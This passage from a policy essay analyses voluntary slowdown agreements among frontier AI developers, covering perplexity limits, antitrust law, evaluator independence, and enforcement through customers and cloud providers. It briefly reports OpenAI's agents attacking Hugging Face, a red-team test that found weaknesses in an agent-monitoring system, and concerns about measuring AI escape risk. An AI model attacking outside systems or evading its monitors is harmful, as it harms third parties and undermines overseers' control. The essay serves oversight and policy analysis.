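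The limits depend on a developer's own safeguards rather than on what its rivals do, so the temptation to cross a limit early stays the same in the payoff table. A developer could also decide its understanding was good enough and move on while others waited, unless someone else judged whether it had reached the milestone.

Still, the proposal led to a small exchange of secrets between rivals, in stages and without a contract, which earlier pledges had not done. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, although Pachocki acknowledged that this showed competitors where the company stood. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) followed on 4 December with Anthropic's record. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said this was a response in kind.

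#### Why the measure is in dispute

Perplexity has advantages over compute as a basis for limits. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called these gains a very large part of the recent acceleration. A limit on chips would not account for them, while perplexity would reflect those that improve prediction.

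Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable because it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. Developers could easily game it. Limiting loss would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict.

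Unlike with most tests, a developer near the limit would want a worse score on this measure. It could, for example, leave the kind of text the test uses out of the first training stage, then add it later. Testers would therefore have to check for deliberately poor results, as well as for the usual problem of models that have already seen the test questions.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same perplexity but different release dates, using an index that combines many capability tests. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with an error range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and it would probably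 have a smaller effect because developers would move resources into work the limit did not cover. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies.

Halving the speed would still reduce the risk. In Gan's model, if all three developers took 36 months over the takeoff period instead of 18, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 35 percent. The comparison is loose because the model slows developers by giving research less compute rather than by limiting one kind of training.

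Developers could also measure the speed of research directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. The third is close to what Gan's common rule would limit. On the first, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so a rival would want someone else to check it.

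### When is a slowdown an illegal cartel?

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or cut output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harm. An agreement to develop AI more slowly resembles an agreement to cut output, since customers would wait longer for better products. Felstead (2025) lists output limits, the division of markets and the exchange of sensitive information as the main legal risks for AI companies that cooperate on safety.

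Governments have previously accused rival companies of agreeing to slow down technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce smog, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros. They had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

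Those agreements delayed a technology that protected the public, while a pacing agreement would delay one that might endanger it. But good intentions may not be a legal defence. In 1978 an American engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices led to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety.

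Companies can do several things at much lower risk. Each can adopt a limit on its own, which may be why Pachocki proposed that developers use the measure individually. Companies can also lobby the government together for a law that binds them all, because American law protects joint petitions, and they can write safety standards together. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standards work under the rule of reason. A 1984 law, which Congress later extended to standards bodies, also protects those that notify the government from triple damages. But that law covers cooperation on research, so it is a poor fit for an agreement to do less research.

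Even lawful cooperation carries some risk. Gan cites lawyers who warned that the Accord's regular meetings might raise antitrust concerns because they bring competitors together. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping prices, product plans and release dates off the agenda, but those in a pacing agreement would need to discuss release dates most of all.

Congress could create an antitrust exemption, or "safe harbour", as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Felstead surveys similar reforms for AI safety. The president already has a narrower option under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements that serve national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement get a defence against antitrust claims, but the attorney general first has to find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. The Trump administration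 used this law in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies during the pandemic.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. That is true of evaluators and audits, but a joint limit on speed would expose the companies to a legal risk that the government has shown no wish to remove.

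### Would a pact protect the leaders?

Berkowitz reports that Sacks made the same accusation in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that otherwise their calls would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", which means using regulation to keep out competitors.

A voluntary speed limit for the leading companies would at first shrink their lead, because smaller developers could use the time to catch up, just as firms outside a cartel gain from its members' restraint. The leaders would therefore want everyone else to join, and a rule that covered everyone would keep the companies in their current order. Expensive audits would also help keep that order, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones.

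Leaders may also profit from a pact for legitimate reasons. In Gan's model, each developer's payoff more than triples when all three follow the common rule, because they are much more likely to avoid a catastrophe. The model has no prices, so none of this gain comes from charging customers more. In practice, a company that no longer had to spend as much on its next model might face less pressure to cut prices. Regulators would struggle to tell from profits whether companies had joined for safety or to keep prices up.

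The terms of a proposal are better evidence of its purpose. A rule that applies only above a high level of capability or spending does little to keep out newcomers, and an exemption limited to safety and speed does not protect agreements on prices. An exemption without those limits, like the one the companies reportedly sought, is more suspect.

Sacks's dare would not settle the matter, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would refuse to slow down alone even if it wanted everyone to slow down. A better test would be to offer the leaders a speed limit that exempted smaller companies until they came close to the frontier, because a company that mainly wanted protection from newcomers would have little reason to accept.

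## What must evaluators and deployers commit to?

Companies that need an audit usually hire their own auditor, as the signatories of the White House Accord will. Suppose a factory pays an auditor 100 a year to measure its pollution, and the auditor values each year's fee at 90 percent of the previous year's. The auditor's future fees are then worth 900, which it would lose if an honest report made the factory hire someone else. If a regulator re-checked one report in five, the fine for lying would have to exceed 4,500, or 45 years of fees, to deter the auditor. If the factory cannot choose or dismiss its auditor, the auditor loses no fees by being honest, and a small fine is enough.

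Many auditors would be honest whatever they were paid, but factories choose their auditors. If one auditor in ten is lenient, factories with something to hide will look for that one. Shipowners facing expensive repairs used to do the same by switching classification societies, which inspect ships and certify that they are sound. The leading societies now pass a ship's record to the new society, which has to make sure that the owner has completed any overdue repairs. AI evaluators could similarly promise to pass on their findings when a developer changes evaluator.

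### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit an audit every year. The factories used to choose and pay the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups, and 233 of them got the new system, which had three main parts:

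- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated one from the factory.
- Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass.

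Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report wrongly that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful about the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories differ from one another). Most of the cut came from the worst polluters.

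The experiment introduced random assignment, the central pool and the re-checks together, so it cannot show which mattered most. The factories also had reason to care about the reports, because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. An accurate audit of an AI developer will have less effect if nobody can impose comparable penalties.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

#### Access

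In his September essay calling for pacing, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. The team's six members have company computers, desks, and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

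METR had already been working inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying data on training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

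A pacing agreement would need outsiders to measure a developer's speed, and METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that they can. But its range is too wide to enforce a limit. If developers had agreed not to exceed 1.5 times the old rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. Records of how a company divides its compute would probably give a firmer answer.

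#### Freedom to publish

The terms on which METR can publish its findings have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. In an earlier METR study of their internal models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

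For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the removed material could have helped other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

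Anthropic's reason for the cuts is plausible, because inspections that reveal a leader's methods can make an agreement fail. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the cuts as necessary to get the assessment at all, but thinks Congress should demand the full version.

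Rivals in a pacing agreement need to see the evaluator's evidence unless they trust the evaluator as the organisers of a clinical trial trust their monitoring committee. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that such trust would be premature. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, says nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough to prove or disprove. If only the verdict is public, other researchers cannot find the evaluator's mistakes or develop better standards.

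Cotra's objection is strongest for judgements about whether a model is safe. It is weaker for questions of fact, such as how many chips a company used for training last month. An agreement could therefore let evaluators publish a bare verdict on whether a developer kept to its compute limit, but require much fuller evidence for any claim that a model is safe.

Even with these restrictions, METR has published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report leaned on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days after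 that review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. However, companies that invite evaluators in may have the least to hide, so these cases are weak evidence of how a reluctant developer would behave.

#### Employees who can talk to evaluators

Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. A dispute at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. In October it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

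ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak said the company had blamed the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers said Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

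OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. The researchers also wrote that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because employees who don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator will tell it less.

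OpenAI continued to work with METR. METR's *Updates* include a test, published on 22 October, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by committing in advance to let staff tell the appointed evaluator anything relevant to its work, without asking a manager first. The evaluator would have to keep the information confidential, and someone outside the company's management would settle disputes. Developers will probably resist such a broad permission, since an employee could use it as cover for leaking to a friend at an evaluator. Limiting the permission to named evaluators and recorded channels would reduce that risk.

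#### Pay and appointment

Donors fund METR, which accepts no payment for its evaluations. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can withstand losing any one company's goodwill more easily than a firm that depends on audit fees.

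Control over access can still put the same pressure on evaluators as fees. If a developer can end an evaluator's access after an unfavorable report, the evaluator can lose the information that makes its work valuable. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but METR cannot study Anthropic's internal models unless Anthropic gives it access. An agreement could reduce this dependence by fixing the length of an evaluator's appointment and preventing the developer from ending it early without the other parties' consent.

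Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but since late 2025 the two have had a partnership to help clients use Anthropic's models, so an unfavourable report could hurt Accenture's own sales.

Developers could follow Gujarat's example by paying into a common fund in proportion to their size and letting an independent body assign evaluators. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can examine a frontier developer and some of them specialise. Instead, each developer could choose one evaluator, and the other parties could choose a second to repeat part of the first one's work. Putting a team the size of METR's at each of six developers would take only 36 people, so finding enough qualified people is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

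According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Factories in Gujarat were also legally required to submit annual audits, but most of the reports were unreliable. The value of the Illinois audits will depend heavily on who chooses the auditors and whether anyone re-checks their work.

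#### Protecting secrets

An evaluator that works for several developers holds secrets belonging to all of them, which makes it a target for spies and thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a digital key and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit for public AI models. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through part of the network that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

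Developers will not give access to evaluators they think might leak their information or let it be stolen. Evaluators would therefore have to meet a common security standard, keep each developer's information separate, and bar staff from trading on what they learn or moving directly to a rival developer. These commitments would remove one respectable reason for developers to refuse access. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, warns that without deeper access, evaluators and governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

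### How customers can raise the price of cheating

An evaluator can publish an unfavorable report but cannot punish anyone. Customers can punish a developer by refusing to buy from it without a current audit. Researchers faced a similar loss when the leading journals refused to publish unregistered clinical trials.

In the standard payoff table, a developer that advances while its rival holds back gets 3.2 instead of 2.5. If advancing requires it to refuse or fail an audit, and the customers it loses are worth more than 0.7 to it, the developer is worse off than if it had held back, even if its rival never responds. The share of customers that would have to leave depends on how much of the 3.2 comes from sales.

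| Share of the payoff that comes from sales | Share of sales the developer would have to lose |
|---|---|
| All | 22% |
| Half | 44% |
| A quarter | 88% |
| A fifth | More than all of them |

The rule would therefore work well against a company that depends on its revenue, but poorly against a company or government that expected to gain something far more valuable than sales.

If all the customers who leave a racing developer go to the rival that held back, the rival's payoff rises from 0.6 to 1.3. That is more than the 1.0 it would get by joining the race, so it has less reason to fear holding back alone. If slightly more than 0.7 moves to the rival, each developer does better by holding back whatever the other does. Mutual racing is then no longer an equilibrium, whereas it remains one with the inspections in Gan's model.

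#### When the advance is secret

Customers can respond to a secret advance only after someone discovers it. Even then, their response can backfire, because a developer that gains many customers by holding back may decide not to restart its own research after catching a rival cheating. The rival then keeps its lead and loses only sales.

| Value of the sales a cheat loses once caught | Chance of discovery needed if the rival restarts | Chance needed if the rival keeps waiting |
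|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | Cheating always pays |
| 0.7 | 24% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 70% |
| 2.2 | 16% | 32% |

If the rival restarts, losing customers adds to the punishment for breaking the agreement, so inspectors can do a little less. If the rival waits instead, lost sales have to replace the threat of a race, and they are a poor substitute unless they are very large. Customers can prevent this by boycotting only the developer that broke the agreement first. A rival that restarts in response would then keep its new customers, so it would again prefer restarting (1.0 plus the new sales) to waiting (0.6 plus the same sales).

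### Existing rules of this kind

#### Procurement

The US government already buys some things this way. Under FedRAMP, a programme begun in 2011, federal agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that have passed a common security review, usually with the help of an accredited outside assessor. Defence contractors used to vouch for their own computer security, but in November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a rule requiring many of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor to win contracts.

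Visa, Mastercard and other card companies compete but share a security standard for shops that take their cards. Large shops need a yearly assessment, and shops that fail can face fines or lose the ability to accept cards, which few could survive. The assessments are far from perfect. The American retailer Target passed in September 2013, and by mid-December thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. Shops often hire their own assessors, which was also the weakness of Gujarat's old system.

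#### Insurance

An insurer has a direct interest in accurate inspections because it pays for the accidents. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, had its own inspectors check the boilers it covered. An inspector who overlooked a crack could cost the company money, whereas a lenient auditor in Gujarat kept its clients.

Some AI insurers are trying the same approach. AIUC, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Many ordinary insurers are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, a widely used set of American policy forms has let them exclude damage caused by generative AI from general business cover. If a deployer can't get any cover for AI, its insurer has no influence over which model it picks.

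Insurers also have little reason to worry about how far a loss exceeds what they can pay, because a catastrophe that bankrupts an insurer costs it the same whether the damage is ten or a thousand times its assets. Insurers are therefore likely to have the most influence over smaller accidents, such as an agent deleting a client's records.

#### Cloud providers

Cloud providers rent computing power to developers and sell developers' models to other companies, so they could stop doing both for a developer that breaks its commitments. They have acted quickly in other disputes. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, about a day after warning it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after finding evidence that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

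A cheater that lost its computing power would have to stop while its rival caught up. Its payoff in the table would fall from 1.0 to 0.6, and the chance of discovery needed to deter it would fall from 32 percent to 27 percent. Cloud providers can also see how much computing power a customer uses, so they may notice a forbidden training run before anyone else does.

But the largest cloud providers are not neutral. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and Google also trains its own frontier models. A provider might overlook a breach by a company it partly owns, or be too eager to punish a competitor. It should therefore act on an independent evaluator's finding, not on its own judgement. Enforcement by cloud providers would still not affect developers that own their data centres.

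### Would buyers keep to the rule?

As long as the rule deters cheating, buyers give up very little by following it, since every leading developer has an audit and there is no better model to turn down. They give up more when somebody breaks the agreement and offers a stronger model. A bank that refused it might lose business to banks that used it, while everyone would share the benefit of its restraint.

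Suppose all of a developer's payoff comes from 20 equally large customers. Deterring it requires customers who make up 22 percent of its sales, so at least five of them (25 percent) have to follow the rule. If exactly five do, none can drop out without ending the deterrence, but each also has to believe that the other four would turn down the better model. Such a small group would be fragile, and competitors that agreed to boycott a supplier could break antitrust law.

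These problems are smaller for a government because it is a single large customer and can write the rule into its contracts. But it can also use its purchasing power to seek fewer limits on AI. In February 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

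Regulators of particular industries may be more promising. A bank supervisor that required every bank to use only audited models would remove the disadvantage of being the first to refuse an unaudited one. The rule would cover only banks in the supervisor's own country, so international banks might still object that foreign competitors had better tools.

Most deployers also can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. A hospital buying appointment software, for example, has nobody who can assess how a frontier model was tested. Buyers would need a simple public list of developers that currently comply, like the register customs officers use to check Bluetooth products. Whoever ran the list would decide which evaluators counted, and developers would have a strong interest in getting lenient ones accepted. The body that assigns evaluators could also keep the list, provided developers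 had no vote on the assignments or the list.

A simple list could also mislead buyers, who might take "has kept to the agreed limits" to mean "is safe". Deployers can correct some of this misunderstanding because they see how models behave in daily use. If they sent incident reports to the evaluator as well as the developer, the developer could not hide a recurring fault by dealing with each customer separately.

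Finally, a deployer must be able to switch developers. A company that has built all its systems around one developer's models will find it hard to switch when that developer loses its audit, and the developer will know this. A deployer that promises to buy only audited models should therefore keep a second supplier ready, even though this costs money in years when nobody cheats. Common protocols such as MCP make switching easier.
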